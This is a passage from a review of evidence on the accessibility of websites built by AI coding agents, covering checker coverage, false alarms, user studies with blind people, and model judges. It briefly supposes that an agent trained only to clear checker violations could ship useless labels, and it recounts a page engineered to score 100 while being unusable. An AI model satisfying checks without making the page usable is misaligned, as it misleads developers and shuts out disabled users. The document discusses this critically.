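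The company behind a model doesn't reliably predict how accessible the model's websites will be either. OpenAI's models took the top four places on the leaderboard, except for a near tie with MiniMax M1, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came last of the four models that Huq and colleagues tested later in the year, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 came first. The two results don't contradict each other, because the leaderboard includes none of those four models and the tasks and scores differ too. But they suggest that a developer should not choose a model for accessibility based on how its predecessors ranked.

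Faint text was the most common violation in both studies. It made up 82.8% of the violations in AIMAC and a similar share in Huq and colleagues' sites. Links without text came next, at 10.8%.

### Whether people do any better

Inaccessible generated pages are a problem for disabled people even if human developers would have done no better, but whether agents are to blame depends on how accessible the human-written pages would have been. *Human or LLM?* (Suh, Tafreshipour and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with human developers on the websites of ten open-source projects, including Django and Flutter. A model summarised each block of the human code, and a separate copy of the model, which could not see the original, rewrote the block from the summary without being asked to make it accessible.

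Suh and colleagues measured the inaccessibility rate, which is the number of elements with a violation divided by the number that could have had one. The models did better on average with both of the checkers they used:

| Checker | Human code | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Equal Access | 0.425 | 0.347 | 0.348 |
| QualWeb | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.113 |

The advantage was less consistent across projects than the averages suggest. GPT-4o beat the human code on six of the ten projects with either checker. Qwen2.5-Coder beat it on seven according to IBM's checker but on only three according to QualWeb. Its better QualWeb average comes entirely from the Flutter site, without which the human code would be slightly ahead.

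The kinds of fault also differed. According to IBM's checker, GPT-4o produced about half as many contrast problems as the human developers and over 70% fewer problems with text alternatives for images. It did worse on several faults that involve ARIA and on links with unclear names. The model seems to have learned the simplest rules well but to copy more complicated patterns imperfectly.

The study's design may have helped the models. They didn't have to plan a website, because the division into blocks and the description of each block came from human-written code. Suh and colleagues confirmed that the rebuilt pages kept the original layout. An agent that builds a meal planner from a prompt makes many more decisions itself. Suh and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which 88 web developers asked ChatGPT for complete websites, and 84% of the results had accessibility problems.

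The best-known figures for the wider web come from WebAIM's yearly survey, the WebAIM Million. Its checker, WAVE, scans each home page after scripts have run and styles have been applied. It found WCAG failures on 94.8% of the pages in 2025 and 95.9% in 2026. Faint text was the most common problem here too, affecting 79.1% of home pages in 2025.

All of Huq and colleagues' sites had failures, compared with 95.9%, but they used three checkers on several states of each site, so they had more chances to find one. AIMAC found about 14 violations per page against WebAIM's 56 errors, but the commercial home pages carry advertisements and other third-party code that a newly generated page doesn't have. None of these comparisons shows that agents are worse than people at the parts of accessibility that checkers detect, and Suh and colleagues' results suggest that models can be somewhat better at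 the basics. Even so, if agents only matched the sites people make, nearly every site would still have detectable barriers.

It also makes the cause of the faint text harder to identify. Rewards for attractive screenshots may have encouraged faint text, or the models may have copied it from the pages they learned from, where it is the most common fault. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring text contrast before and after training with those rewards.

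### Whether AI caused the rise in 2026

Many people in the accessibility field connect the rise from 94.8% to 95.9% with AI. Gullo (2026), in *AI Is Breaking the Web Faster Than It's Fixing It*, argues that models trained on an inaccessible web reproduce its faults while nobody checks the output. WebAIM is more cautious. Its 2026 report, quoted by McSaveney (2026) in *Websites got less accessible in 2026 as AI sped up the build*, says the trends "likely reflect" broader changes in web development, including more third-party code and more AI-assisted coding. In a later post about the setback on its own site, WebAIM attributes the problem to organisations that find it easy to overlook disabled users, and doesn't mention AI as a cause.

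The survey doesn't record who or what wrote a page, so it can't test the claim directly. The figures for the previous years also make the rise look less unusual:

| Year | Home pages with detected failures | Errors per page | Elements per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 95.9% | 56.8 | 1,173 |
| 2025 | 94.8% | 51 | 1,257 |
| 2026 | 95.9% | 56.1 | 1,437 |

The share of failing pages was the same in 2026 as in 2024, and the average page had slightly fewer errors. Errors per page rose by about 10% in 2026, but WebAIM (2024) reported a larger rise of 13.6% from 2023 to 2024. That earlier rise came before coding agents such as Claude Code existed, so errors can rise this much without them.

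Matthias Ott suspects that a statistician would call the latest change in the share of failing pages normal variation. Ed Summers, GitHub's head of accessibility, said much the same on a panel that Gustafson (2026) transcribed in *Fixing Accessibility After the Fact Is Too Late*, noting that the number of errors per page has stayed between about 50 and 60 for years. Summers works for a company that sells an AI coding tool, but the figures are consistent with his claim. With a million pages, random sampling could hardly produce a change of 1.1 percentage points. Still, the list of popular sites and the habits of their developers change every year for many reasons, so we can learn little about any single cause from one year's change.

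Pages have also grown. The 2026 figure for elements comes from *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026), an article by Agiledrop, a web agency that sells accessibility services. The article describes it as a 22.5% increase in one year, but that is the increase since 2024. The increase from WebAIM's 2025 figure is 14.3%. If the count is right, errors per hundred elements fell slightly, from 4.1 to 3.9, and larger pages could account for the whole rise in errors.

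Even then, AI could be partly responsible, because agents may be one reason pages are getting larger. Use of ARIA attributes also rose by 27% in the year to 2026, and Suh and colleagues' results suggest that models use ARIA badly. But in the year to 2025, ARIA use rose by 18.5% and pages grew by 7.1%, while errors fell by about 10%, so neither trend always leads to more errors.

The argument from training data also doesn't explain why errors would rise. If models reproduce the average of the web, as Gullo says, replacing human code with generated code should leave the number of errors per page roughly unchanged. Generated pages would raise it only if they were worse than the pages they replaced, and the comparisons with human code don't show that. A better test would compare errors on individual sites before and after their developers started using agents, alongside similar sites whose developers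 didn't use them.

AI could create more barriers for disabled people even if the average number of defects per page stays the same. Navin Thadani, whose company Evinced sells accessibility testing, argued on the same panel that generated code will probably have about as many defects per page as human code, but that there will be much more of it. Someone who cannot use a clickable `div` would then encounter more of them. WebAIM's survey would not show this increase because it scans a million home pages every year, regardless of how many websites exist.

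## What automated accessibility checkers detect and what they miss

The error counts in the previous section all came from accessibility checkers, so they leave out whatever a checker cannot detect. A checker can reliably detect a form field with no label, but it cannot determine whether a label makes sense, and it usually misses faults that arise only while someone is using the page.

### How axe-core scans a page

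Axe-core, a free checker from Deque, runs as a script in the browser after a page has loaded. By then the browser has run the page's own scripts and worked out each element's computed styles, meaning its final colours, size and visibility. Axe-core reads these styles along with the elements and their attributes, so it checks the page visitors receive rather than the files the agent wrote.

The checker then applies its rules, each of which selects certain elements and checks something about them. For example, the rule for button names selects every `<button>` that isn't hidden, works out its accessible name and fails the button if the name is empty. In *Accessibility Metatesting*, Pool (2023) counted 138 tests in axe-core.

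This can give the less accessible version of a control a cleaner report. Suppose the clinic's booking button shows only a calendar icon, drawn by the stylesheet, with no text. Axe-core reports the native `<button>` version because it has no name. The clickable `div` version is worse, since keyboard users can't reach it, but axe-core reports nothing because the rule doesn't select `div`s and axe-core doesn't count a click handler as a failure.

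Axe-core rates each violation as minor, moderate, serious or critical. The rating depends on the type of fault, not its place in the page. An unlabelled field is critical whether it is a newsletter box in the footer or the date-of-birth field the clinic requires for a booking. The report lists each violation with its severity and the HTML of the faulty elements. A separate list contains elements that a person needs to review because axe-core could not decide.

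The contrast rule shows how both outcomes arise. Say the clinic prints its opening hours in a bluish grey, `rgb(148, 163, 184)`, on white. To find the grey's relative luminance, axe-core divides each colour channel by 255 to get a value c, then converts it to a linear amount of light:

((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

(Very dark channels use a simpler formula.) The results are 0.296 for red, 0.366 for green and 0.479 for blue. WCAG weights them by how bright each colour looks to the eye:

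L = 0.2126 × 0.296 + 0.7152 × 0.366 + 0.0722 × 0.479 ≈ 0.36

Against white, the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.41, or about 2.56, well below the required 4.5, so axe-core reports a serious violation. If the clinic put its hours over a photograph instead, the formula would have no single background colour to use, so axe-core would list the text for review.

### A missing label, a useless label and a lost place

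The clinic's booking form needs a phone number. An agent might write the field like this:

```html
<span>Phone number</span>
<input type="tel" name="phone">
```

When a form field's only label is nearby text that isn't linked to it in the code, a sighted person can read the label, but the field has no accessible name. Axe-core reports this as a critical violation. A rule can detect the problem because it only has to check whether the field has a name.

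The next version passes:

```html
<label for="phone">Field 2</label>
<input type="tel" id="phone" name="phone">
```

A blind visitor now hears "Field 2" and still doesn't know what to type, but an agent that aimed only to clear the violation could stop here. To recognise this fault, a checker would have to understand what the field is for, which is why some newer tools use language models.

Other faults don't exist in the page at any single moment. Suppose visitors choose an appointment time in a dialog:

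```html
<button type="button" id="pick">Choose a time</button>
<div id="times" role="dialog" aria-modal="true"
     aria-label="Choose a time" hidden>
  <!-- list of times -->
  <button type="button" id="done">Done</button>
</div>
```

```js
const pick = document.getElementById('pick');
const times = document.getElementById('times');
const done = document.getElementById('done');

pick.addEventListener('click', () => {
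  times.hidden = false;
  done.focus();
});
done.addEventListener('click', () => {
  times.hidden = true;
});
```

This code passes the scan with the dialog open or closed, because the buttons and the dialog have proper roles and names. But when the visitor presses "Done", the element that had keyboard focus disappears, and the script doesn't move focus. A screen-reader user may land at the top of the page and have to find the form again. The missing line is `pick.focus()`, at the end of the last function.

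Scanning the page at several points in time, as Huq and colleagues did, would not reveal this fault, because the scans do not record where focus went between them.

### Why coverage figures range from 4% to 57%

Several well-known figures for how much of accessibility a checker covers are based on different measures, and some give the share of success criteria covered. Fischer, Lundell and Gamalielsson, in *Coverage of web accessibility guidelines provided by automated checking tools* (2025), ran several checkers on the websites of Swedish public bodies and found that the tools cover only one sixth of all WCAG criteria. WAVE alone covers 13 of 86 (15%), according to He, Huq and Malek's *Enhancing Web Accessibility* (2025), as cited by Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues in *InterA11y* (2026). Deque's *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report* gives a higher figure for axe-core, 16 of 50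 (32%).

The counts are similar, at roughly 13, 14 and 16 criteria (one sixth of 86 is about 14). The proportions differ mostly because the totals differ. Deque counted only the criteria at levels A and AA, while the 86 include level AAA, which W3C does not recommend requiring for whole sites.

A criterion also counts as covered if a checker can detect any failure of it, however few. Deque's own data show how much this matters. The company compared automated and manual findings from over 2,000 first audits of customers' pages, with 294,958 failures in all. Automated tests found 57.38% of them, but the share varied enormously:

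| Success criterion | Failures in the audits | Share that automated tests found |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4.3 Contrast | 88,714 | 83.1% |
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | 23,701 | 67.6% |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | 48,287 | 54.4% |
| 3.3.2 Labels or Instructions | 2,537 | 20.4% |
| 2.5.3 Label in Name | 527 | 6.1% |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | 9,412 | 2.5% |
| 2.4.3 Focus Order | 9,553 | 0% |
| 2.4.7 Focus Visible | 7,312 | 0% |

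Automated tests found 234 of the 26,277 failures in the last three rows, less than 1%. Huq and colleagues' checkers therefore probably missed many keyboard failures on the agents' websites.

Deque sells accessibility testing, so it benefits from a high overall figure, but it counted a fault in a shared header once rather than on every page, which it says lowered the result. A bigger concern is that the figure depends heavily on faint text, which makes up 44% of everything the automated tests found. Another 18% are failures of criterion 4.1.1, which covered badly formed HTML and which W3C has since removed from WCAG. The automated share falls to 53% without 4.1.1, and to 37% if faint text is also excluded.

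Tests with planted faults give lower figures. The UK's Government Digital Service filled a page with 143 accessibility barriers and scanned it with ten tools (*What we found when we tested tools on the world's least-accessible webpage*, 2017). The best tool found 37%, or 41% if prompts for a manual check count as detection. Google's developer tools found 17%, and the ten tools combined missed 29%. *How do automated accessibility checkers compare?* reports a later round with 142 barriers and 13 tools, in which individual tools found between 13% and 40%.

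One reason for the gap is that the test page gave rare barriers as much weight as common ones, whereas real pages contain a lot of faint text. The test page may still have made the tools look better than they are, because it had no scripted replacements, like the clinic's `div`, for standard form controls. Steve Green, commenting on the results, wrote that such replacements made up most of the serious failures his team encountered.

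*FLOW-A11Y* (Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing, gives a range of about 30 to 57% and attributes it to independent analyses. The upper end is not independent, because it matches Deque's own figure. The paper cites four sources for the range as a whole and doesn't show which one supports the lower end.

The lowest estimates come from consultants. According to heise's *Automated Accessibility Testing on the Web*, Adrian Roselli and Steven Faulkner are among the experts who put detection at 4 to 10% in field tests. In *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, Roselli (2023) argues that WCAG is about people rather than code, so many of its requirements depend on context. The checker's share shrinks as reviewers find more of these context-dependent problems by hand. Consultants who sell manual reviews also have an interest in low estimates, the opposite of Deque's.

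Deque's table is more useful to a developer than any of the totals. After an agent has fixed everything axe-core reports, most of the remaining faults will be ones that take keyboard testing or some judgment to find. WCAG doesn't cover every barrier either. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered.

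### Checkers that disagree, and false alarms

Pool ran nine checkers on 121 web pages of interest to CVS Health, an American health company, and sorted their tests into 245 issues. QualWeb reported 23,715 instances and Continuum only 3,089, but no tool made another redundant, because in every pair each tool found more instances of some issue than the other did. For 112 of the issues, only one tool reported any instances. Counts differed widely even when tools tested for the same fault. WAVE found 240 links without accessible names, while the Nu Html Checker found two.

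Fischer and colleagues attribute such differences to the size and inconsistency of WCAG's documentation, along with ordinary programming problems in the tools. This helps explain why the two checkers that Suh and colleagues used gave such different rates for the same human-written code. Comparing models is meaningful only if the same checker, with the same settings, scans the code from all of them.

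Pool took every report at face value. His reason was that litigators reportedly use automated tests to find websites to sue, so even a mistaken report can cost a company money. As a result, his study cannot show how many of the extra findings were real.

Zhong and colleagues tested 11 rule-based checkers on 682 small test cases for ten accessibility criteria that often need manual testing. A little under half of the cases had a fault. On average, 36.4% of the failures that the checkers reported were false alarms. Only axe-core had no false alarms. The researchers then searched for the best combination of rules from all 11 tools. It found only 33.5% of the faults, and 30.3% of its reports were wrong.

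Many of those cases were unusual, so checkers are probably wrong less often in practice. On 197 elements from real pages, labelled with the help of accessibility experts, 2.4% of axe-core's reports and 9.7% of the combination's were false alarms.

To keep axe-core accurate, Deque reports a fault as a violation only when it is certain, which means leaving out likely faults that it can't confirm. Wilco Fiers, who was helping to lead W3C's work on testing rules, wrote in a comment on the British government's test that tools allowing fewer false alarms overlook more real failures. An expert can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but a coding agent may respond by changing code that already worked. A cautious checker therefore seems the better choice for unsupervised use, provided nobody takes a report with no violations as proof that the page is accessible.

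### Following a task instead of scanning a page

Fliti and colleagues designed FLOW-A11Y to find faults such as the clinic's lost focus. A tester describes a task in ordinary language, for example searching the US National Park Service's website for parks in California and moving through the results with the keyboard. A browser agent carries out the task while the system records key presses, screenshots, page changes and which element has focus after each step.

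The system then gathers the evidence relevant to each of 45 success criteria. If the task produced no evidence for a criterion, for example because nobody pressed a key, the system gives no verdict on it. Otherwise, a language model judges the evidence and has to cite specific records for any failure. The system withdraws a failure if those records don't exist and reduces it to a warning if they are only indirect evidence.

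The agent completed 17 of 19 tasks on public websites. Fliti and colleagues had manually identified 31 failures in those tasks. FLOW-A11Y reported 29 failures, of which 12 were real. It found four of the nine faults in focus order and three of the five cases where visitors could not see which element had focus, but neither of the two status messages that assistive technology would have missed. A browser agent given only general instructions to look for accessibility problems found none of the 31.

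FLOW-A11Y finds faults that a scan of one moment cannot, but a developer who investigated every failure it reported would waste more than half of the effort. Zhong and colleagues had better results with InterA11y, which lets a language model operate the page and read the output of a simulated screen reader. On real pages, InterA11y found 52.7% of the keyboard and focus faults, and 8.8% of its reports in that category were wrong. The best combination of rules found 42.9%, with 25% of its reports wrong. These tests judged individual elements on saved copies of pages, whereas FLOW-A11Y had to complete whole tasks on live sites, so the scores of InterA11y and FLOW-A11Y aren't directly comparable.

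### Pages that pass and still shut people out

Lighthouse, Google's tool for rating web pages, runs a selection of axe-core's rules and turns the results into an accessibility score out of 100. In *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, the web developer Manuel Matuzović started with a simple, accessible page and made it unusable while keeping its accessibility score at 100.

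He put `aria-hidden="true"` on the whole page, which removes its contents from the accessibility tree, so a screen reader can't read any of it. He also added a short script that cancelled every key press. The page scored 100 in Lighthouse even with these changes and a stylesheet that hid the mouse pointer, blocked clicks and made the text almost invisible.

By October 2021 Lighthouse had started to detect two of these tricks, and Matuzović found a way around each. For example, Lighthouse now deducted points for `opacity: 0.03` but not for `filter: opacity(0.03)`, which looked the same. The experiment shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee any minimum level of usability. Nobody would publish such a page in earnest, though, so it isn't evidence of how often clean scans mislead people.

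An accessibility overlay is a plug-in that changes how a page looks or behaves in the visitor's browser without permanently changing the site's code. The company accessiBe sold one called accessWidget for $490 a year for sites with under 1,000 pages. accessiBe claimed that adding one line of code would make a website fully compliant with WCAG within 48 hours, and that a new scan every 24 hours would keep it compliant.

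In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint alleging that these claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc* relied on manual testing of sites that used the overlay. The text alternatives for pictures of steak and bison included "Brown bread on white ceramic plate". A reservation form trapped keyboard users, who could not move to another month. On some shopping sites, screen readers did not announce when a customer added an item to the cart. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the sites they checked by hand.

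The complaint doesn't include automated scan results, so it doesn't show that these sites would have passed a scan. But several of the faults are kinds that scans tend to miss. A simple rule can confirm only that the picture of steak has a text alternative, and the form traps people only when they try to leave it.

AccessiBe settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's order, made final in April 2025, required the company to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming that its automated products can make any website compliant with WCAG unless it has evidence. A clean scan would not be enough evidence by the standard in the complaint. The FTC cites W3C and the university institute behind WAVE there for the view that no automated tool can determine on its own whether a site is accessible.

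## What disabled people find when they use the pages

The estimate that WCAG covers only about half of the problems blind people have with websites comes from watching them use websites. *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) reports tests with 32 blind people on 16 websites, with ten people on each site. The participants tried two or three tasks per site, such as booking concert tickets or finding information about council tax, and said aloud what they were thinking. They paused to rate each problem they met as cosmetic, minor, major or catastrophic. They met 1,383 problems, including 51 on the one site that satisfied every WCAG 2.0 criterion.

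### Problems that the guidelines leave out

For each problem, Power and colleagues looked for a WCAG 2.0 criterion that clearly addressed it. They found none for 49.6% of the problems. For another 42%, a criterion existed but the page didn't meet it. For the remaining 8.4%, the page met the criterion and the participant had the problem anyway.

Many of the problems that no criterion covered were about where information was placed. Participants confidently followed a link that didn't lead to what they expected (88 cases), or eventually found the information somewhere they didn't expect (99 cases). On a motoring organisation's website, for example, people looking for driving tips were surprised to find them under "Learn to Drive". An accessibility checker has no rule for this, and an agent could satisfy every criterion and still build such a site.

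The last 8.4% suggest that some criteria require too little. Of 117 problems with unclear links, 41 occurred on pages that met the criterion on link purpose. In 16 cases a page had a text description of a video, which is enough at level A, but the participant wanted a spoken one.

Power and colleagues argue that an accessibility standard should cover problems like confusing menus, which some people would leave out as usability problems because they can trouble anyone. They say that accessibility is about whether disabled people can use the web, and that blind people rate the problems they share with sighted people as more severe than sighted people do.

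The study is old enough that its participants used Internet Explorer 8. WCAG has since gained criteria, including one on status messages, so the share of problems that no criterion covers may be lower today. But none of the newer criteria cover where to put driving tips. Checkers cover even less than WCAG does. *ScreenAudit* (2025) cites research in which blind and partially sighted people encountered 40 types of problem on mobile websites and apps, four of which checkers could detect.

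### Fewer violations, but not always fewer problems

Power and colleagues also audited each site's home page by hand. Five of the sites show how loosely the audits matched what people experienced:

| Website | WCAG 2.0 criteria failed | Violations | Problems that users met | Catastrophic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFLegal | 0 | 0 | 51 | 6 |
| Royal Mail | 7 | 103 | 54 | 7 |
| British Museum | 8 | 86 | 156 | 23 |
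| JISC | 13 | 216 | 51 | 15 |
| Ticketmaster | 35 | 1,118 | 198 | 28 |

Ticketmaster had the most violations and the most user problems of the 16 sites, so the researchers excluded it as an outlier and compared the other 15. Users had more problems on sites that failed more of the criteria, with a correlation of 0.54, but the total number of violations had no significant relationship with their problems, possibly because a hundred violations are often one mistake repeated. Fifteen sites are too few to be conclusive, but the result supports Huq and colleagues' decision to include the number of failed criteria in their score, and it is evidence against using a reward that simply adds up violations.

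Websites differ in many ways besides accessibility, so experiments that vary only the accessibility of one site are more informative. For *How compliance with web accessibility standards shapes the experiences of users*, Vollenwyder, Petralito and colleagues (2023) built two versions of an online shop, one with low conformance to the standard and one at level AA. They assigned 66 people with visual impairments and 65 without to one version or the other, and found no significant difference in usability or user experience. Freire (2012), in *Disabled people and the Web*, describes an earlier experiment by Leuthold and others with 39 blind people. Making a website comply with WCAG 1.0 had no significant effect on their speed, errors or satisfaction, but a text version designed for blind people improved all three on search tasks.

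The standard may still help despite these disappointing results. Vollenwyder and colleagues had only about 33 visually impaired people per version, so they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Most participants were also experienced users in a familiar setting, and the visually impaired participants wrote more positive comments about the accessible shop. Some individual requirements seem to help. Freire describes a test by Watanabe in which marking up headings in the code, which lets screen-reader users jump between them, reduced the extra time that blind people needed for some tasks. The test included only four blind people.

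Checker results and users' judgments can also differ for whole groups of websites. Era, Zaman and colleagues (2026) ran three automated tools on 207 Bangladeshi websites and surveyed 103 people. Government sites averaged 25.6 WAVE errors and non-government sites 46.7, but a few very bad sites raised the second average. The median non-government site had 21 errors, compared with 26 for the median government site. In the survey, 82 respondents judged non-government platforms more accessible and usable overall, and two chose the government's. Respondents complained of crashes, late verification codes and a railway site that took money without completing the booking.

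One automated measure did match their answers, as a tool that clicked through the sites found about 16 functional faults per government site and 3.5 per site on the others. But the respondents were mostly students and experienced internet users, and they compared only 20 popular platforms. Era and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not apply to disabled people, so the survey is better evidence about general usability than about disabled people's experience.

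### How much a sighted developer would notice

A developer who tries out a website will find some of the problems that blind visitors would have, but probably only a few. Petrie and Kheir (2007), in *The relationship between accessibility and usability of websites*, gave six blind and six sighted people tasks on the websites of two mobile phone companies. Freire reports the detailed results, from seven tasks per site:

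| | Orange | T-Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that blind people completed | 51% | 66% |
| Tasks that sighted people completed | 70% | 83% |
| Problems that only blind people met | 66% | 57.5% |
| Problems that both groups met | 17% | 10.6% |
| Problems that only sighted people met | 17% | 31.9% |

About a fifth of the problems that blind people met on Orange's site (17 out of every 83) also affected someone sighted. On T-Mobile's site the share was about 16%. Six sighted people together would therefore have noticed at most about a fifth of these problems, and a developer working alone would probably notice fewer. A Norwegian study by Rømen and Svanæs, which Freire also describes, had a similar result with a more varied group. Seven people with visual impairments, motor impairments or dyslexia and six people without disabilities used two municipal websites. About 18% of the problems that the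 disabled participants met also affected someone without a disability.

Developers can improve on this by using a screen reader themselves. In a study by Mankoff and others, five blind people found 29 problems on four websites in a laboratory, and the researchers then compared other ways of finding the same problems. Web designers with little or no experience of accessibility found the most when they used a screen reader, ahead of an automated tool, designers without a screen reader, and a second group of blind people working remotely. Freire notes, though, that the two groups of blind people may have differed in expertise.

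Petrie and Kheir also asked how serious each problem was. Participants largely agreed with one another and with the researchers, but their ratings did not match the priorities in the guidelines. In a smaller study by Harrison and Petrie, users rated six accessibility problems as catastrophic, and none of the six fell under a guideline with the highest priority. Both studies used WCAG 1.0, so they don't directly test the current levels. They are still a reason to check severity weights, such as those AIMAC uses to calculate its debt, against disabled people's ratings before training an agent on the weights.

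Fixed weights also don't account for what people are trying to do. *A11yLTLNav* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lost keyboard focus. Someone can recover if the next control is easy to find, but may be stuck if the page has changed and they no longer know where they are.

### Three blind testers on six generated websites

Huq and colleagues recruited three testers through a mailing list for blind programmers and other professionals. In 90-minute sessions, each tester tried the same tasks on six of the agents' websites. Agents had built three of the sites without accessibility guidance. The same combinations of agent, model and reasoning effort had built the other three with a general accessibility skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads when it is relevant to the task.

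The table shows the number of issues that each of the three testers reported. The checkers' results are for the versions without the skill.

| Website | Elements flagged by checkers | Criteria failed | Issues without the skill | Issues with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course catalogue | 6 | 4 | 4, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| Meal planner | 15 | 2 | 10, 7, 5 | 9, 5, 6 |
| Travel journal | 25 | 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

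The travel journal had the most flagged elements but the fewest issues. Faint text, the most common fault on the agents' sites, probably explains much of this, because a blind tester doesn't see it. In a 2004 study by Britain's Disability Rights Commission, which Freire describes, poor contrast was among the main problems for every group of disabled people except blind people. The 25 flagged elements could therefore seriously hinder someone with low vision but barely affect these testers.

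The meal planner's faults were more relevant to the testers. It failed two criteria, which must be the ones on contrast and on the names and roles of controls, because every planner in the study failed those. Its tasks also involved long forms, which gave the testers more chances to get stuck. A total count of faults that affect different people can't predict how much trouble any one group will have.

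With the skill, the number of reported issues fell from 38 to 32. Among the nine pairs of results (three testers on three projects), five improved, three stayed the same and one got worse. If the skill had no effect and each change was equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, a split at least as uneven as five to one would still occur about 22% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because all three testers used the same three pairs of sites and an agent's results vary when it repeats an identical request.

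A high accessibility score doesn't guarantee trouble-free use. Huq and colleagues chose the sites from the highest-scoring quarter for each project, but every tester still reported at least one issue on every site. People with less technical experience might well have reported more.

Three testers can't show how common a problem is, and they can easily miss a problem altogether. If a fault affects one in ten screen-reader users, three testers will all miss it 73% of the time (0.9³). Ten testers, the number Power and colleagues had on each site, would miss it 35% of the time. The testers also varied, with one reporting ten issues on the planner and another only five. And a count of issues gives a slightly confusing heading as much weight as a form that nobody can submit.

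### When a fix for one person creates a barrier for another

In several runs with the skill, agents gave controls longer, more descriptive labels that left out the visible words, as on the clinic's mislabelled button. Speech-input users rely on those words.

An agent can have a sensible reason for adding such a label. Suppose the clinic lists its doctors, each with a button that shows only the word "Book". A blind visitor who jumps from button to button hears "Book, button" over and over, with no indication of which doctor each one is for. An agent might write:

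```html
<button type="button" aria-label="See Dr Osei on Monday">Book</button>
```

This solves the blind visitor's problem, but someone who says "Click book" gets no response. Both people can use this version:

```html
<button type="button" aria-label="Book with Dr Osei on Monday">Book</button>
```

The label now starts with the visible word and still identifies the doctor. If several buttons match the command, someone using speech control may have to choose among them, but they can reach the right one. An agent that asked only blind people for feedback would have no reason to prefer this version.

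Other conflicts have no single solution, such as the one between people who need high contrast and people who need low contrast. A site can let visitors adjust the colours or offer separate versions. The text version that Leuthold's group designed worked well for blind people. However, Theofanos and Redish, who observed 16 blind people using US government websites, found that organisations often updated text versions less frequently than the main site. Coding agents could make it easier to keep both versions up to date, though someone would still have to ask for it.

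### People whom the studies leave out

Most of this evidence comes from blind people, which is understandable because they seem to face the most barriers. In the Disability Rights Commission's study, 50 disabled people attempted 913 tasks on 100 websites. Blind participants completed 53% of their tasks, compared with 76% for partially sighted participants, 83% for dyslexic participants, and 85% for participants with physical or hearing impairments.

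But blind people's results don't represent those of all disabled people. Freire tested the same 16 websites as Power and colleagues with 32 blind, 19 partially sighted and 13 dyslexic people. The blind participants were probably the same people Power and colleagues had tested. All three groups had trouble with confusing navigation. Blind people also often had problems with keyboard access and form labels, partially sighted people with the size and contrast of text and controls, and dyslexic people with difficult language and a lack of search features and spelling aids. An agent that fixed only the problems blind participants reported could leave many of the other groups' problems in place.

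Few people with motor disabilities took part in these studies. Rømen and Svanæs had two and Huq and colleagues had none, so nobody has confirmed with speech-input users how much the agents' mismatched labels hinder them. None of the tests included people with intellectual disabilities or memory problems. Checkers don't fill this gap because, as Wanscher and colleagues point out, W3C's guidance on cognitive disabilities includes advice, for example on organising content, that goes beyond the testable criteria. They also cite a review which found that research on language models and accessibility rarely involves disabled people.

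The participants in these studies also tend to be confident computer users. Most of Power and colleagues' participants rated their computer experience at five or more out of seven, and none was over 65. Someone who has recently lost their sight and is still learning to use a screen reader may give up on a page that these participants could manage.

### Measuring whether people can use a page

A sound test starts with a task people would want to do. For the clinic, a researcher might ask participants to book a particular appointment and then check the clinic's records, because someone can believe they have booked when they haven't. The results should show who finished alone and who needed help.

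Time and errors matter as well. In tests by Coyne and Nielsen (2001), 20 blind, 20 partially sighted and 20 sighted people tried four simple tasks:

| Group | Tasks completed | Average time | Average errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 12.5% | 16 min 46 s | 2.0 |
| Partially sighted | 21.4% | 15 min 26 s | 4.5 |
| Sighted | 78.2% | 7 min 14 s | 0.6 |

The partially sighted group did worst on errors but completed more tasks than the blind group, which shows why a test needs more than one measure. These figures are 25 years old and don't describe today's websites.

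Participants should also rate the severity of each problem when it happens, as those in Power and colleagues' study did. This helps developers decide what to fix first. But rating problems and thinking aloud both slow people down, so researchers who want accurate times should time people in separate sessions.

Test participants should use their own assistive technology, with their own settings. Power and colleagues adjusted the settings for each participant but offered only one version each of two screen readers. Participants' own versions of JAWS, the most popular screen reader, ranged from 5 to 11. Testing at home avoids this problem but can hide the cause of a failure. Participants in the Disability Rights Commission's study did 78% of their tasks at home, and one of the main problems for blind people was "incompatibility" with their screen readers. Freire notes that the researchers couldn't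 investigate this further. Recording the session and saving a copy of each page would let researchers trace the fault to the code.

Orange's *Accessibility user testing* recommends testing with disabled people once a product mostly complies with the guidelines. This keeps participants from spending time on missing labels that a checker could have found. Waiting until then is less suitable for comparing two coding agents, because repairing the pages first would remove some of the differences between the agents' work.

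A comparison like that also needs many more people than Huq and colleagues had. Suppose half of screen-reader users can complete a booking on one agent's page and three quarters can on another's. A researcher would need nearly 60 people for each page to have a four in five chance of detecting this difference. At the $60 that Huq and colleagues paid each tester, one comparison would cost about $7,000. Fewer people would be enough if each tried both pages in random order, but even then a laboratory could not test every page a model produces during training.

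## Model judges and simulated users as stand-ins for disabled people

Researchers have looked for substitutes for disabled testers that can check far more pages. Some give a page's code to a model judge, a language model that evaluates another model's output against stated criteria, and ask whether the page's labels make sense. Others build agents that operate the page from the keyboard or through a screen reader. Both approaches find faults that rule-based checkers miss, but researchers have mostly tested them against planted faults or experts' opinions, rarely against what happens when disabled people try the same tasks.

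### Labels that exist but don't help

If the clinic's website has a photograph of the entrance with the text alternative "image", axe-core accepts it, but a blind visitor learns nothing from it. *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs* (Calò, Gurita and De Russis, 2026) examines how often generated pages have faults like this. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) wrote 300 interfaces from prompts based on real websites. The same three models then judged the interfaces, each using the HTML and a description of six types of fault.

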